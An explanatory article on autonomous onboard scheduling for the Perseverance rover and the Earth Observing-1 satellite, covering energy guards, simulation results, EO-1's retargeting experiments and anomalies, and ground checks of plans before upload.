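The Sol Wide guard looks at the energy balance of the whole plan instead of the charge at one moment. The ground software compares two energy levels in the nominal schedule. The level E1 is the one after the scheduler has placed the nominal mosaic and everything ahead of it in the scheduling order, and E2 is the level after it has placed all the activities. The difference is the energy that the remaining mandatory activities need. When the scheduler on the rover tries a larger version, the energy level must satisfy:

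$$E \geq E_{\text{handover minimum}} + (E1 - E2)$$

Suppose E1 is 80 percent, E2 is 65 percent and the handover minimum is 50 percent. The remaining activities need 15 percentage points, so the energy level after the scheduler places a larger mosaic must be at least 65 percent. If the level would be 68 percent with the 200-second version and 61 percent with the 400-second version, the rover can take only the 200-second one. If earlier work used less energy than predicted, both levels would be higher, and the 400-second version might also reach 65 percent.

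The ground software ignores the battery's maximum charge when it calculates this reserve, because otherwise it could underestimate how much energy an activity needs. Suppose the charge would reach 110 percent of the maximum without the activity and 95 percent with it. The activity uses 15 percentage points, but capping the charge at 100 percent would make it seem to use only 5. The rover still applies the maximum when it runs the plan.

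A plan can also have enough energy at handover but run too low earlier in the sol, before the battery has recharged. To reduce this risk, the ground software simulates the plan many times with different activity durations. It looks for runs in which the rover misses a mandatory activity after choosing a larger version of an earlier one. If it finds one, it raises the guard's required energy level by a fixed amount. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that fixed steps could make the guard too cautious, and suggest searching for a more exact value.

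### Running the scheduler again

The other method, which Agrawal and colleagues call Multiple Scheduler Invocation, needs no limits calculated on the ground. The rover plans with the nominal mosaic until shortly before the mosaic is due. The scheduler then builds a complete schedule with the largest version. If that schedule includes all the mandatory activities, the rover keeps it. If not, the scheduler tries the next largest version, and it returns to the nominal one if none of the larger versions fit.

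Because this method builds complete schedules, it can use free time that the time guard doesn't count. If nothing else is due until 2,000 seconds, it can accept a 400-second mosaic at 600 seconds, provided there is enough energy. It also corrects the mistake with the sky picture. The schedule with the 400-second mosaic leaves out the picture, so the scheduler rejects that schedule and tries the 200-second version.

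Agrawal and colleagues tested two rules for when to begin these reruns. With Time Offset, the reruns begin a fixed time (15 minutes in the simulations) before the nominal mosaic is due to start. With Switch Ready, they begin when another activity has just ended and the mosaic is next. Switch Ready reruns use more up-to-date information, since Time Offset reruns have to count any unfinished activities as taking their full predicted time. But Switch Ready may leave too little time for the reruns.

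The scheduler commits to an activity shortly before it starts and can no longer reschedule it after that. If the scheduler commits to the nominal mosaic before the reruns are complete, the rover has two options. With Commit, it keeps the nominal mosaic and stops trying larger versions. With Veto, it removes the nominal mosaic from the schedule and continues the reruns. Veto gives the rover another chance at a larger version, but the next schedule may have no room for any mosaic.

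A choice can also go out of date if another activity ends early after the reruns but before the mosaic starts, because the scheduler then has to run again. In the design, it keeps the larger version it has already chosen, but that version passed the test as part of a different schedule, and the new schedule may not have room for all the later mandatory activities. The rover could avoid this by not rescheduling until it has committed to the mosaic, but it would then lose the time the other activity had saved. Agrawal and colleagues left this alternative for later work.

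The reruns also take processor time from the rover's other software. The rover can limit this by enforcing a minimum delay between runs, but a longer delay gives the nominal mosaic more time to become committed. At the six-second average later recorded on Mars, three runs would take about 18 seconds, well within the 15 minutes that Time Offset allows. Gaines notes that a single run can take tens of seconds, so Switch Ready could have much less time to spare.

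### The simulations

Agrawal and colleagues published the 2019 paper at a workshop, and a journal version with two more authors followed in 2021. For the workshop paper, they tested the methods on a workstation version of the rover's scheduler. They began with eight "sol types", which were JPL's best available examples of the work Perseverance would do in a day. Each contained 20 to 40 activities. The team made ten variants of each sol type, 80 in all, by adding one switch group. Each group had a nominal version of an activity and versions that took two and four times as long.

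They simulated every variant 20 times, which gives 1,600 simulated sols for each method at a given starting charge. In each run, the software drew the actual duration of every activity from a normal distribution with a mean of 90 percent of the predicted duration. They set the spread so that 10 percent of durations would exceed the prediction, which implies a standard deviation of about 7.8 percent of the predicted duration. They shortened those longer durations to the predicted value, so no activity took longer than predicted.

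Under this model, the 600-second activity in the earlier example would take about 540 seconds on average. About one time in five, it would finish by 500 seconds, early enough for the 200-second mosaic. It would almost never finish by 300 seconds, so the rover would need to save time on several activities to fit the 400-second version under the time guard. Five such activities in a row would save about 310 seconds on average.

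Agrawal and colleagues assumed that Curiosity's activities ended about 30 percent early, but used a smaller figure in the model because the Perseverance team wanted to plan with less margin. If the 600-second activity typically ended 30 percent early, it would take 420 seconds and usually leave time for the 200-second mosaic. A switch group would therefore help a team more if it planned cautiously, and the benefit would shrink as the team's predictions improved.

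Each mandatory activity earned one point, including whichever version of the switch group the rover ran. In a separate score for the switch group, the nominal version earned nothing, the version twice as long earned half a point, and the version four times as long earned one point. An average of 0.5 could mean that the rover always ran the middle version, or that it ran the longest half the time and the nominal version the other half. Because mandatory work came first, the team compared switch-group scores only among methods that kept all the mandatory activities.

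A comparison scheduler received the actual duration of every activity in advance. It tried the largest version first, then the smaller ones, and kept the first that left room for all the mandatory activities. No real rover could have this information, so the scheduler's score served as an upper bound for the other methods.

The simulations gave these results:

| Method | Mandatory activities dropped | Score for larger versions |
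|---|---|---|
| Always take the largest version | About 1 in 4 sols | Not compared |
| Always take the middle version | About 1 in 14 sols | Not compared |
| Fixed Point guard with the looser time rule | About 1 in 25 sols | Not compared |
| Sol Wide guard with the looser time rule | About 1 in 10 sols | Not compared |
| Reruns with Veto | Some | Not compared |
| Fixed Point guard | None | Well below the best methods |
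| Sol Wide guard | None | Close to the upper bound |
| Reruns with Switch Ready and Commit | None | Lower than with Time Offset |
| Reruns with Time Offset and Commit | None | Close to the upper bound |

For comparison, Agrawal and colleagues cite Curiosity's record of about one dropped mandatory activity every 90 sols. Always taking the largest version would drop mandatory activities more than 20 times as often. Always taking the middle version would drop them about six times as often, so a team could not count on even a somewhat larger mosaic fitting every day.

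With the looser time rule, using the Sol Wide guard led to more dropped mandatory activities than always choosing the middle version. The energy check could not make up for a bad time limit. In some cases, starting with a fuller battery made the result worse, because the rover then had enough energy to choose a larger version that displaced mandatory activities.

Veto, by contrast, caused losses because the scheduler sometimes removed the nominal mosaic to try for a larger one and then could not fit any version back into the schedule. This risk was greatest in one of the eight sol types, which had especially little spare time. Commit avoided these losses by accepting the smaller mosaic.

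Among the methods that kept all the mandatory activities, the Fixed Point guard gained the least because it always checked the battery at the same time of day. Suppose the nominal mosaic is due to end at 13:00 with the battery at 60 percent, followed by a higher-priority drive. If the morning's work ends half an hour early, the drive can start earlier too, and the battery may be down to 57 percent by 13:00. The guard then blocks a larger mosaic, although the rover has only used the drive's energy sooner than planned. The Sol Wide guard checks the energy available when the scheduler makes its choice, so it can better account for work that finished early.

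The Fixed Point guard also did worse when the starting charge exceeded 80 percent of the maximum. With the battery nearly full, the rover often could not store the energy it saved by finishing early. A larger mosaic could then take the charge below the guard's value, even when earlier activities had left plenty of time. Both rerun methods that used Commit did better as the starting charge rose.

Time Offset scored higher than Switch Ready because the 15-minute head start gave the scheduler more time to try larger versions before it committed to the nominal one. The simulations do not show whether 15 minutes is the best offset. A longer one would leave more time for the reruns but would use older information.

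Chien, Agrawal and Chi (2019) conclude in a JPL research poster, *Validation of Flight and Ground Autonomous Scheduling*, that this analysis supported the flight software team's decision to use repeated runs. The results support that decision, provided the software uses Time Offset and Commit. Repeated runs scored about as well as the Sol Wide guard, without requiring the ground team to calculate a new guard for each plan. But Chien, Agrawal and Chi also co-wrote the paper, so their poster is not independent confirmation. In 2022, Gaines and colleagues still planned to introduce switch groups in a later phase of the Onboard Planner's deployment.

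### Limits of the tests

Four methods kept every mandatory activity, but this does not prove that they always would. If the 1,600 simulated sols had been independent, finding no losses would be consistent with a true loss rate of up to about one in 530 sols, at 95 percent confidence. They were not independent, because all came from the same eight sol types. An unusual sol with tighter time windows could cause losses that did not occur in these tests.

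The tests also left out activities that run late, a common reason for losing later work. Larger versions could make this problem worse. If a mosaic takes 10 percent longer than predicted, the 100-second version ends 10 seconds late and the 400-second version 40 seconds late. The time guard allows either version to end at the same planned moment, with no extra margin for the larger one. A mandatory activity with a narrow start window might still start in time after a 10-second delay but not after a 40-second one.

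Neither guard reserved data storage, because Agrawal and colleagues expected time and energy to be more limiting. A 4x4 mosaic has four times as many frames as a 1x4 mosaic, so it could still cause problems on a sol with little storage left. The team planned to add data volume to the method later.

The largest gap is that every simulated plan had only one switch group, whereas the mission wanted to use several. Three groups of three versions give 27 combinations, and at six seconds per run, the rover could test them all in under three minutes. Five such groups give 243 combinations, which would take about 24 minutes to test, longer than the 15-minute head start.

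The design avoids this growth by trying each version at most once, which would limit five groups to 15 runs. But the scheduler would have to settle one group before considering the next, and the order could change the result. Suppose the rover has 9 spare watt-hours and two mosaics with the versions described earlier. Upgrading the first mosaic to 400 seconds uses 8.3 watt-hours, leaving too little to upgrade the second. The rover could instead upgrade both to 200 seconds for 5.6 watt-hours. Both outcomes earn one point under the scoring used in the tests, but scientists might strongly prefer two medium mosaics to one large and one small.

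## Choosing what to observe next: Earth Observing-1

EO-1's planner worked from observation requests, unlike Perseverance's planner, which uses activities with commands written in advance. Software on the satellite could also analyze an image and use the result to choose the next observation.

NASA launched EO-1 in November 2000 to test new instruments for imaging land. The satellite orbited at an altitude of 705 kilometers and was in contact with the ground five to eight times a day, for about ten minutes each time. The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment used the satellite's Hyperion camera, which recorded the ground in 220 bands of visible and infrared light. An image typically covered a strip about 7.7 kilometers wide and 42 kilometers long.

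The experiment added three main programs to the satellite. One analyzed images for signs of events such as eruptions, floods and the breakup of sea ice. Another, CASPER, planned the observations. The third, the Spacecraft Command Language, was the executive. It turned CASPER's plan into commands and passed them to the satellite's original flight software.

### Two images of Mount Erebus

On 7 May 2004, EO-1 took an image of Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica, and took another the same day without new instructions from Earth. The test log in JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* lists Erebus at night as the first target. The follow-up was to be either Erebus again or Stromboli, a volcano in Italy. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues (2006), in *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One*, give the times in GMT:

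- **13:40:** EO-1 took the first image and stored it on its data recorder.
- **13:50 to 14:18:** The software copied part of the image into working memory. It could use only 12 of the 220 bands.
- **14:18 to 14:47:** The analysis program found increased heat. It does this by counting hot pixels and comparing the total with the count from an earlier image. The program then requested another image of Erebus.
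- **14:47 to 15:03:** CASPER added the new observation to the plan and dropped the one of Stromboli.
- **15:58:** EO-1 sent a summary of the detection to Earth at its next ground contact.
- **20:10:** The executive carried out the new plan, and EO-1 took a second image of Erebus in daylight.

The software had a new plan 83 minutes after the first image. EO-1's orbit brought it back over the volcano five hours later. In routine operations, scientists would have waited 7 to 14 days for the processed image, and planning a new observation would have taken another 5 to 12 days. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that people could respond faster to an urgent event, but only with a lot of extra work.

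Erebus was also an unusually good target for a quick response because EO-1's near-polar orbit brought polar sites into view more often than others. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) gives a minimum of five daytime and five nighttime passes in each 16-day cycle, or one every 1.6 days on average. At that rate, EO-1 would rarely have had a second chance to observe a volcano near the equator within six and a half hours.

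### Looking again or moving on

JPL's engineers published two versions of this cycle, both using Mount Etna as the example. In the 2005 paper by Chien and colleagues, the software requests another image of Etna if there is new volcanic activity. If there is no activity, EO-1 doesn't send the image to Earth. *Mission Operations with Autonomy*, by Rabideau, Chien and colleagues, describes the same version.

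In the other version, EO-1 sends the image to Earth if the software finds fresh lava in it. The software requests a new observation only if it finds none, and then picks the target with the next highest priority on the list. This version appears in JPL's validation report and in Sherwood, Chien and colleagues' *Operational Lessons Learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*.

Taking another image is useful when an event changes from one pass to the next, and moving on is useful when scientists want to check many volcanoes and expect most to be quiet. The Erebus test seems to have combined the two. Stromboli was already in the plan, so EO-1 would presumably have observed it if Erebus had been quiet.

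In other tests, EO-1 also either switched to a new target or took another image of the same one. On 17 March 2004, it took an image of the Great Sand Dunes, checked it for clouds and then switched to Port-au-Prince. On 12 May, in a flood test, it took a second image of Lake Monona in Wisconsin. By 2005, scientists normally asked for another image of the same target at the next opportunity if the software detected an event.

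### What people supplied in advance

People made most of the decisions behind a response before EO-1 took the first image:

| Part of the response | What people supplied | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Requests for particular scenes | Planned the observations |
| Priorities | A ranking of the requests | Used the ranking when requests conflicted |
| Detection | An algorithm and the threshold for a response | Analyzed the image and applied the threshold |
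| Follow-up | The scene to observe after a detection | Added the scene to the plan if the image met the threshold |
| Overflights and pointing | A table of times and directions for the targets | Looked up the values it needed |

The US Geological Survey managed image requests. Many targets were visible on each orbit, but EO-1 could usually observe only one or two. Rabideau and colleagues report that people ranked the requests according to who had made them, whether a customer was paying and whether the event would soon be over. Scientists also chose the settings for the image analysis, and the team tested the requests on the ground before sending them.

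Ground software, not CASPER, calculated when EO-1 would pass over each target and how it would have to point. To let CASPER reorder observations without new calculations, Rabideau and colleagues proposed turning the satellite to face straight down after every image. Each turn toward a target would then start from the same orientation, so the same settings would work in any order. The drawback was that EO-1 would sometimes make unnecessary turns.

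JPL says that people on the ground also had to upload the follow-up scene before the detection program ran. This made longer responses difficult. Scientists wanted EO-1 to observe a target on its next five passes after a detection, or to keep returning until the event ended. But a prediction made two weeks ahead could be wrong by a couple of seconds, enough to miss a quarter of the intended scene, which lasted only about eight seconds.

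A possible follow-up also affected the weekly schedule, because it might clash with a ground contact or need space on the recorder. If the follow-up didn't fit, the planners kept the first image but removed the detection program from the schedule. They had considered dropping the first image too, but this left gaps they could not always fill.

It is less clear how EO-1 would have followed a flood into neighboring areas. Several papers say that the software could request images of adjacent regions on later orbits to find how far the water had spread. None explains how the software would have obtained location and pointing data that people had not uploaded. JPL's requirement for follow-up scenes implies that people had to upload the data for those regions too. The Lake Monona test doesn't settle the question, since EO-1 returned to the same lake.

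JPL describes the requirement as a practical limit on planning, not as a safety rule confining EO-1 to a closed list. In the procedure JPL describes, however, the software could respond only with scenes that people had already supplied.

### Turning a request into a plan

A request for an image specified little more than the target and a few camera settings. CASPER expanded it into more than 78 activities. Some adjusted the reaction wheels, which turn the satellite, and then pointed it at the target. Others warmed up the instruments, opened their covers, took calibration images and recorded the scene. EO-1 then had to close the covers and turn back toward Earth. People first had to give CASPER an accurate model of these activities and the rules for combining them.

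EO-1 made about 100 observations a week, which involved roughly 7,800 activities. Chien and colleagues estimated in 2005 that a fully detailed plan for a week would have needed 224 megabytes of memory, but CASPER had only 32. It therefore kept most of the week as a rough plan, with simple rules such as one observation per orbit. It filled in the details only for the next 24 hours and deleted observations from the plan once they were over.

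Even 24 hours was probably close to the memory limit. If a week needed 224 megabytes, one day would need 32, which was all the memory CASPER had. According to the same paper, detailed planning covered only about the next six hours and used around 16 megabytes.

CASPER found workable plans by a method called iterative repair. Tran, Chien and colleagues, in *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning*, explain it with the example of a full data recorder:

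1. Add the requested observations to the plan and look for conflicts, meaning any violation of the rules.
2. Choose one conflict to fix. In this case, the observations need more space than the recorder has.
3. Choose a way to fix it. CASPER can add an activity that frees space, remove an observation or move one to another time.
4. If it moves an observation, choose which one to move and find a new start time.
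5. Check the plan again and repeat until there are no conflicts.

The recorder could hold about nine high-resolution images. If it already held eight and the plan included two more before the next downlink, the second would not fit. CASPER could move that image after the downlink, but only to a time when EO-1 would pass over the target. The move might also conflict with another observation, and CASPER would then have to fix that conflict.

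Perseverance's scheduler does not move an activity after placing it in a scheduling run. CASPER could move activities, so it could recover from a poor early choice, but it did not search for the best plan. To make the program smaller, engineers had removed its tools for optimizing a schedule and for systematically revisiting earlier choices. CASPER stopped when it had a plan without conflicts, although it could later restore a deleted observation if there was room.

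CASPER took about eight minutes to plan one observation. EO-1's processor ran at 12 megahertz, and CASPER, the executive and the image analysis shared about half of its capacity. Each observation added dozens of activities, and CASPER had to check how they affected the rest of the plan. At about 14 observations a day, planning took nearly two hours a day.

Sherwood and colleagues describe how engineers reduced the number of possibilities CASPER had to consider. For example, a camera heater might need 30 to 60 seconds to warm up, but CASPER always allowed 60. This saved planning time but could leave the camera idle for up to 30 seconds.

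The slow planning also limited last-minute changes. CASPER ignored any new activity due to start within 40 minutes so that it had time to resolve conflicts. In December 2004, this rule blocked an activity that a replacement scene depended on. The scene then conflicted with the rest of the plan, so CASPER removed it. The team then set a deadline for each upload and held back the whole file if operators missed it.

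### Protecting the satellite

The new software ran on the data recorder's processor, so a crash would not stop the main computer. In an early test in November 2003, the recorder's processor restarted while EO-1 was taking an image, and the main computer switched the recorder off. The team lost the new software and its logs but kept control of the satellite.

Tran, Chien and colleagues (2005), in *Safe Agents in Space*, describe several layers of checks. CASPER planned activities that followed its rules, and the executive checked the satellite's condition again before sending each command, such as whether the radio was in the right mode and the battery had enough energy. After sending a command, the executive checked that the satellite had received it and, later, that the command had worked as expected.

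The original flight software had its own fault protection. It could reject a dangerous command from any source, including people on the ground, and put the satellite into a safe state.

The Hyperion camera, for instance, could overheat if it stayed on for more than 19 minutes. Operators checked that every command to turn it on had a matching command to turn it off in time. CASPER planned both commands together, and the executive could turn the camera off if it stayed on too long. If all these safeguards failed, the fault protection would shut the camera down. Tran and colleagues did not want to rely on fault protection, because it might not cover every hazard.

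The layers were not completely independent. Engineers generated some of the executive's checks automatically from CASPER's model, so an error in the model could also appear in those checks. The executive also received readings too slowly to check every command in time. For some urgent commands, engineers left out several checks, and the executive sent those commands much as the original flight software would have.

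### False alarms in flight

Tran and colleagues describe four anomalies from 2004 and 2005. In all four, the satellite was working properly, but the software had wrong or incomplete information about it.

On 1 April 2004, EO-1 was due to analyze an image of sea ice at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska. The software first extracted the bands it needed from the image, but a timing bug made this step appear to have failed. CASPER had already committed to the first analysis program and could not withdraw it, so the executive blocked it. A second program was due an hour later, which gave CASPER time to remove it from the plan. The layers worked as designed, but EO-1 never analyzed the image.

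In July 2004, the executive blocked a scheduled downlink. Its model required the transmitter to have the correct voltage and current before it was switched on, but those readings were valid only afterward. Because the downlink had not happened, the executive also did not clear the recorder. This saved the images, and operators started the downlink by hand. The team had missed the error because its test equipment had no real transmitter and always showed the readings of a transmitter that was switched on.

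On 31 January 2005, operators made an unscheduled contact and switched on the transmitter. CASPER's plan for the next contact included switching the transmitter on, but its rules did not allow this if the transmitter was already on, so CASPER deleted the contact. The operators later switched the transmitter off again, but CASPER did not restore the contact, because it risked adding it too close to its start time. The team fixed the problem by removing the rule, after deciding that this would not endanger the satellite.

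The last anomaly, on 26 February 2005, did no harm. A camera cover had closed, but the processor was too busy to register the change, so the executive sent the close command again.

The mission lost little in these cases, but CASPER's repairs could also cause larger losses. On 21 February 2005, according to JPL, CASPER tried to resolve an overlap between two observations and left the satellite in a state that conflicted with every later observation. It kept deleting them, and EO-1 lost 11 scenes before operators stopped the software. In June, another overlap led CASPER to open the instrument covers without planning to close them, but the executive closed them before turning the satellite.

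JPL had counted about 25 anomalies by July 2005, four of which caused scenes to be lost. Errors in the models of the satellite were the most common type. The layers prevented serious damage, but they could not ensure that EO-1 would make the observations people wanted.

### The flight record

The team introduced the software in stages. It tested cloud detection on the satellite in March 2003 and the executive in May. In July, EO-1 carried out plans that CASPER had made on the ground. On 8 January 2004, CASPER planned an image and its downlink on the satellite for the first time.

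Sherwood and colleagues write that the first closed-loop observations, in which the software analyzed one image and used the result to request another, took place in April 2004. JPL's test log lists an earlier success on 17 March, when EO-1 switched to Port-au-Prince after the cloud check. The later date may refer to responses to scientific events, since EO-1 first responded successfully to an image of sea ice on 29 April. The team completed its planned tests on 14 May. By then, five retargeting tests had succeeded, three of them by observing the same place again.

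In November 2004, the mission made the software its primary system for planning and running the satellite's work. Sherwood and colleagues reported in 2005 that it had run more than 200 trigger experiments and planned over 2,000 image takes. By 8 August that year, JPL's totals had risen to more than 300 experiments and 2,700 image takes. EO-1 used the software until the mission ended in 2017.

### What EO-1 gained from choosing

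JPL reports that the software increased the science return per megabyte sent to Earth by more than 100 times. This figure comes from sending less data and does not measure the value of choosing better targets. EO-1 recorded 97,350 megabytes in observations of volcanoes, ice and floods but sent down 837 megabytes of selected or summarized data, a ratio of 116 to 1.

Volcano images show how such a large saving was possible. Active lava often filled only 5 to 30 of the more than 260,000 pixels in an image, so the software could send the locations of those pixels and a few measurements of their heat instead of the whole image. EO-1 would have saved just as much on the same images if it had observed every target in a fixed order.

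A summary also cannot fully replace an image, because a scientist may later want to study something the software left out. JPL nevertheless used the result to support an estimate of the software's financial value. It started with the $2.4 million a year that customers might pay for ordinary images, assumed a tenfold increase in science return and calculated an extra $21.6 million. But customers were paying for complete images, and JPL gives no evidence that they would have paid ten times as much for the new service.

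The second image of Erebus shows more clearly what EO-1 gained by choosing its next observation. Scientists got another view of the volcano within hours of the detection, in place of an image of Stromboli. About 300 retargeting runs followed, but JPL does not report how often the new observation was more useful than the one it replaced, so the total gain is unknown.

Avoiding clouds could have been another major benefit. JPL estimates that clouds cover more than half of the Earth's surface in the middle latitudes at any time, and that discarding cloudy images and observing other targets would double the number of usable images. EO-1 would need enough spare passes to take twice as many images. If half of all images are cloudy, it has to take about 20 to get 10 clear ones. Discarding the 10 cloudy images saves storage and downlink time, but EO-1 has already used the passes on which it took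 them.

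## Checking the options before they are sent

EO-1's onboard checks could stop a bad command, but the satellite sometimes lost an image as a result. Teams therefore look for mistakes on the ground first. They can check a set of approved options in this order:

1. Check that the commands for each activity do what people intend and follow the flight rules.
2. Check the conditions for running the activity, including its start window and anything that must come before it.
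3. Check that the plan stays within its limits on time, energy, power and data.
4. Simulate the combinations of activities that the spacecraft is most likely to run.
5. Run the complete upload through a copy of the flight software.

The early checks mostly cover individual activities, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of activities. The number of combinations grows much faster, so a team has to choose which ones to simulate and rely on limits and onboard protections for the rest.

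### Commands and conditions

Most of the commands inside Perseverance's activities resemble those that ran under a master sequence, but *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) describes two changes. Engineers had to adjust some sequences that relied on exact times, because the planner might start them earlier or later. Cleanup commands now run only if the planner cuts an activity short, so a sequence that finishes normally has to leave its instrument in a known state itself.

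EO-1's engineers gave CASPER old observation requests and compared its commands with the human-written ones the ground team had sent (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004, *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*). If two commands came in a different order, the engineers might have left out a rule. They also fed recorded readings from the satellite back into the software to check when each command took effect.

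Conditions need a different kind of review. Connell and colleagues give the example of a master sequence that starts science observations at 11:54:30 and a drive at 13:12:34. In the Onboard Planner's version, the observations have a time range of 11:30 to 13:30 and should take 53 minutes. The drive must wait for them, needs warm motors and can't overlap with a relay pass. Pictures of the new surroundings must wait for the drive.

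A reviewer can easily overlook a missing condition, because it may cause no trouble on most sols. Without the last rule in this example, the rover would still take the pictures after the drive whenever the drive started on time. But if the motors were slow to warm up, the rover might photograph the place it was about to leave.

Ground software automatically adds some conditions, such as those that keep incompatible activities away from relay passes and stop mechanisms from running while cold. It also has to combine the start windows of observations that share one onboard activity. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues report in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (2025) that the software at first allowed only times that suited every observation. The science teams found this too strict and accepted an approximate method that should work 99 percent of the time.

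### Testing a dependency

A dependency on Perseverance can require an earlier activity to have succeeded, or merely to have finished, even if it failed. A looser version also lets the later activity go ahead if the earlier one is not on the schedule at all. Parjan and Gaines describe seven tests of these rules, and follow one of them through with five activities:

- A and B had no dependencies.
- C required A to have succeeded and B to have finished.
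- D required C either to have finished or not to be on the schedule.
- E required the same of D.

The test engineer let the planner build its first schedule, then sent a command that made A fail. The planner dropped C because A had not succeeded, but D and E could still run.

The engineers chose this arrangement because the rover's drivers planned to use it. While C is on the schedule, D can't run before it, but if the planner drops C, the rest of the sol can continue. If D had required C to finish, the planner would have dropped D as well.

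The looser rule would be wrong for some activities. Suppose C stows the robotic arm and D is a drive. D should start only if C has succeeded, because otherwise the rover could set off with its arm out. The test confirmed that the software follows the rule it receives, but people still have to pick the right rule for each activity.

Another test covered a case that could mislead operators. If an activity is missing from the current plan and the last two plans, the software treats every condition about it as false, even the condition that it is not scheduled. So an activity that may run only if X is not scheduled will never run if operators have left X out of all three plans.

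### Finding out why an activity doesn't fit

Perseverance's team checks the resource limits with a ground scheduler called Copilot, which has the same core algorithm as the Onboard Planner. The team has used Copilot since landing to add wake-ups, shutdowns and heating to the plan. If an activity would break a limit, Copilot leaves it out, much as the rover would. Planners then need to know which limit the activity would have broken.

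Crosscheck, a tool described in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020), helps find what prevents an activity from being scheduled. The scheduler places activities in order of priority, so Crosscheck first finds the earliest point in that order at which the activity would fail. It tries the activity halfway through the list. If the activity fits there, a later item must be causing the problem, and if not, an earlier one must be. Crosscheck keeps halving the range, so it needs only about five runs to search a list of 32 activities.

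It then checks the times allowed by each constraint, first one by one, then in pairs, then in threes, until it finds the smallest set of constraints with no time in common. This could take a very long time with many constraints, but in realistic plans the smallest conflicting set never had more than three constraints.

Suppose a picture takes 30 minutes, must fit between 10:00 and 12:00, and has to follow a drive that ends at 12:15. The camera is free from 9:00 to 13:00. Each constraint leaves enough time by itself, and the camera is free long enough to take the picture either in its window or after the drive. But the window closes before the drive ends, so the planner can extend the window or move the drive earlier.

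Energy shortages are harder to trace because many activities contribute to them. Crosscheck lists every activity that has used energy up to a given time, starting with the one that used the most. In one example from the paper, warming the drive motors took about 232 watt-hours and warming the arm about 162, far more than anything else on the list. Removing a small observation from such a plan would save little energy.

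The paper reports that planners in weekly test sessions could usually tell from Crosscheck's notes what to change, though some terms confused people with no background in scheduling. Crosscheck explains only one schedule at a time, while another tool showed how often activities failed, overlapped or changed order over many simulated runs.

Planners on the ground leave optional activities out of their energy check because, as Hazelrig and colleagues explain, the ground power model is cautious. The rover often has enough energy for these activities even when the model predicts that it won't. The energy check for optional activities therefore takes place on Mars.

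### How quickly combinations multiply

Suppose a plan has three switch groups with three versions each, and four optional activities. The planner chooses one version in each group, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possibilities. Each optional activity either runs or doesn't, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. Together, they allow up to 27 × 16 = 432 combinations.

This does not include order or timing. If the seven activities could run one at a time in any order, the plan would have 236,034 possible sequences. Each could also go differently if an activity took longer than planned or the motors were cold.

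Even 432 cases would be too many for a daily check. JPL's workstation simulator for testing the flight software runs about six times as fast as real time, according to Parjan and Gaines, so simulating one sol takes about four hours. Simulating 432 sols one after another would take 74 days.

Constraints can reduce the number of options. If dependencies fix the order, the 236,034 sequences fall to 432. If operators also allow at most two of the four optional activities, the 16 choices of activities fall to 11, and the total falls to 297 combinations. If spare energy also allows a larger version in only one switch group, and guards enforce this, the 27 choices of version fall to 7, and the total falls to 77. Perseverance doesn't use switch groups. Without them, the same four optional activities would give 16 combinations, or 11 with the cap.

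These limits help only if the planner enforces them on board. Even then, an allowed combination can go wrong because an activity fails halfway, a prediction is inaccurate or the commands contain an error.

### Simulating the most likely sol

Perseverance's team originally intended to simulate the many ways a sol might go before sending a plan, and to guard against the bad ones. Hazelrig and colleagues call this "Simulate the Multiverse". The team now simulates the most likely course of the sol, fixes any real problems it finds, and sends the plan.

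Hazelrig and colleagues argue that this is enough because of how people use the rover. Most cameras work in daylight. Three instruments share the camera mast and its heating, and three others share the end of the arm. The rover can't use the mast while the arm is placing an instrument. The team doesn't have to consider the heating for a blind drive at midnight, because nobody plans one. Together with dependencies, start windows and limits on complexity, these patterns usually determine how the sol will go, even if some activities swap order.

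When the team began using the planner, they limited its possible plans further. Software automatically added constraints to every plan to preserve the order of activities, reduce overlaps and limit how far start times could move. According to Connell and colleagues, this was worth the extra development work because it built trust and made testing easier.

For cases the simulation doesn't cover, the team relies on how it writes command sequences, flight software that settles conflicts between activities, and automatic responses to faults. These protections are better at keeping the rover safe than at making sure it completes its planned work. For example, a single simulation can't reveal a problem that arises only when a cold morning and a long activity coincide. The rover should still stay within its limits on such a day, but it may drop an activity that scientists wanted.

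Heating has caused losses of this kind. If the thermal model is too conservative, it allots so much time to warming a mechanism that the activity starts too late to fit its window, and the planner drops it even though it could have run. Operators can prevent this by adding a dummy activity that makes the rover wake up and start heating earlier.

### Ruling out branching outcomes

Simulating one likely sol would be much less effective if the planner could choose between very different sols. Perseverance's team rules out such branching, so a sol planned for a drive should never turn into a drilling sol.

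Hazelrig and colleagues give limited planning time as the reason. The team can prepare only so much science each day, and a second outcome would need its own commands and checks. It would also complicate the next plan, because scientists would have new surroundings to study after a drive, but a hole and perhaps a rock sample after drilling. With two possible outcomes per sol, a three-sol plan could end in eight ways.

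A drive can still fail or stop short. The team then has to deal with an incomplete sol, but the rover will not have replaced the drive with a different major task.

### Checking the complete upload

The last daily check uses a simulator called SSim, which contains modules from the real flight software. It starts from the rover's latest telemetry, reads the plan file and builds a schedule. It then simulates the sol, including any rescheduling, and produces the same kind of records the rover would send back. Reviewers can see how the whole plan behaves as well as whether each part is valid.

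Unlike the rover, SSim has to use predicted temperatures and battery charge. Its activities also take different lengths of time from the real ones, so it reschedules at different moments. Hazelrig and colleagues add that engineers still hadn't reconciled the mission's three power models by March 2025. Workarounds in the heating software could also use up safety margins without operators noticing.

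When the mission introduced the planner, its criteria for returning to master sequences included any simulator problem that left a gap in command checking. Almost any strange thermal behavior would probably also have prompted a return.

A simulation can also start from the wrong state if the previous sol didn't go as planned. A tool called AutoRML therefore makes a copy of the old plan with times from the rover's telemetry. The copy shows people what the rover did and gives SSim the last known schedule as its starting point.

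### Testing Perseverance's planner

Daily checks of a plan assume that the planner itself works. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, and Parjan and Gaines give these dates for the tests that came first:

- October 2021: The test campaign began.
- Spring 2022: Engineers did most of the software testing for the first release.
- July and November 2022: The team tried the planner on a nearly identical rover on Earth.
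- May to July 2023: Perseverance used the planner in three short trials on Mars.
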